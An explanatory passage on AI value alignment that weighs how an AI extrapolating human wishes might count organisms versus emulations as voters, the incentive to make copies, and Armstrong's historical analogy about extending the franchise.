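In a world with 100 organisms and 10,000 emulations (again, invented numbers), if the scheme counts only organisms, the emulations affect the result only as far as the organisms care about them. If it counts every human-type mind equally, emulations have 99% of the votes. If it uses the earlier weights, with a full vote for each organism and a tenth of a vote for each emulation, emulations still have 91%. Anyone who wanted more influence could make more copies of themselves before the AI began.

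Requiring approval from both organisms and emulations would prevent either group from dominating, but could leave the AI with very few permitted actions. Reserving 90% of the votes for organisms and 10% for emulations would remove the reward for copying, much as adding logarithms does in the budget example, but someone would still have to choose those shares. Avoiding ambiguous situations would mean running the scheme before any emulations existed. A broad concept of "human" is the cautious choice when deciding whom to protect, but not when deciding who votes, because every new voter reduces the influence of the others. Including a body without a mind would make little difference, because it has no present wishes to extrapolate.

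Asking humans to decide who is human would be circular. A more promising approach is to start with the people alive now, on whom the candidate concepts almost entirely agree, and extrapolate their wishes about whom else to include. This still leaves open whose way of reasoning the AI should use, since people who start with the same opinions may refine them differently. Carlsmith compares this with the older question of whose values an AI should be aligned to.

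Armstrong gives a hopeful precedent for starting with a limited group. The American founders wrote that all men are created equal, and he thinks this principle led fairly directly to votes for women. But that took nearly a century and a half, during which the people left out could argue, organise and protest. They might not have that chance if a powerful AI had already acted on the wishes of the original group.
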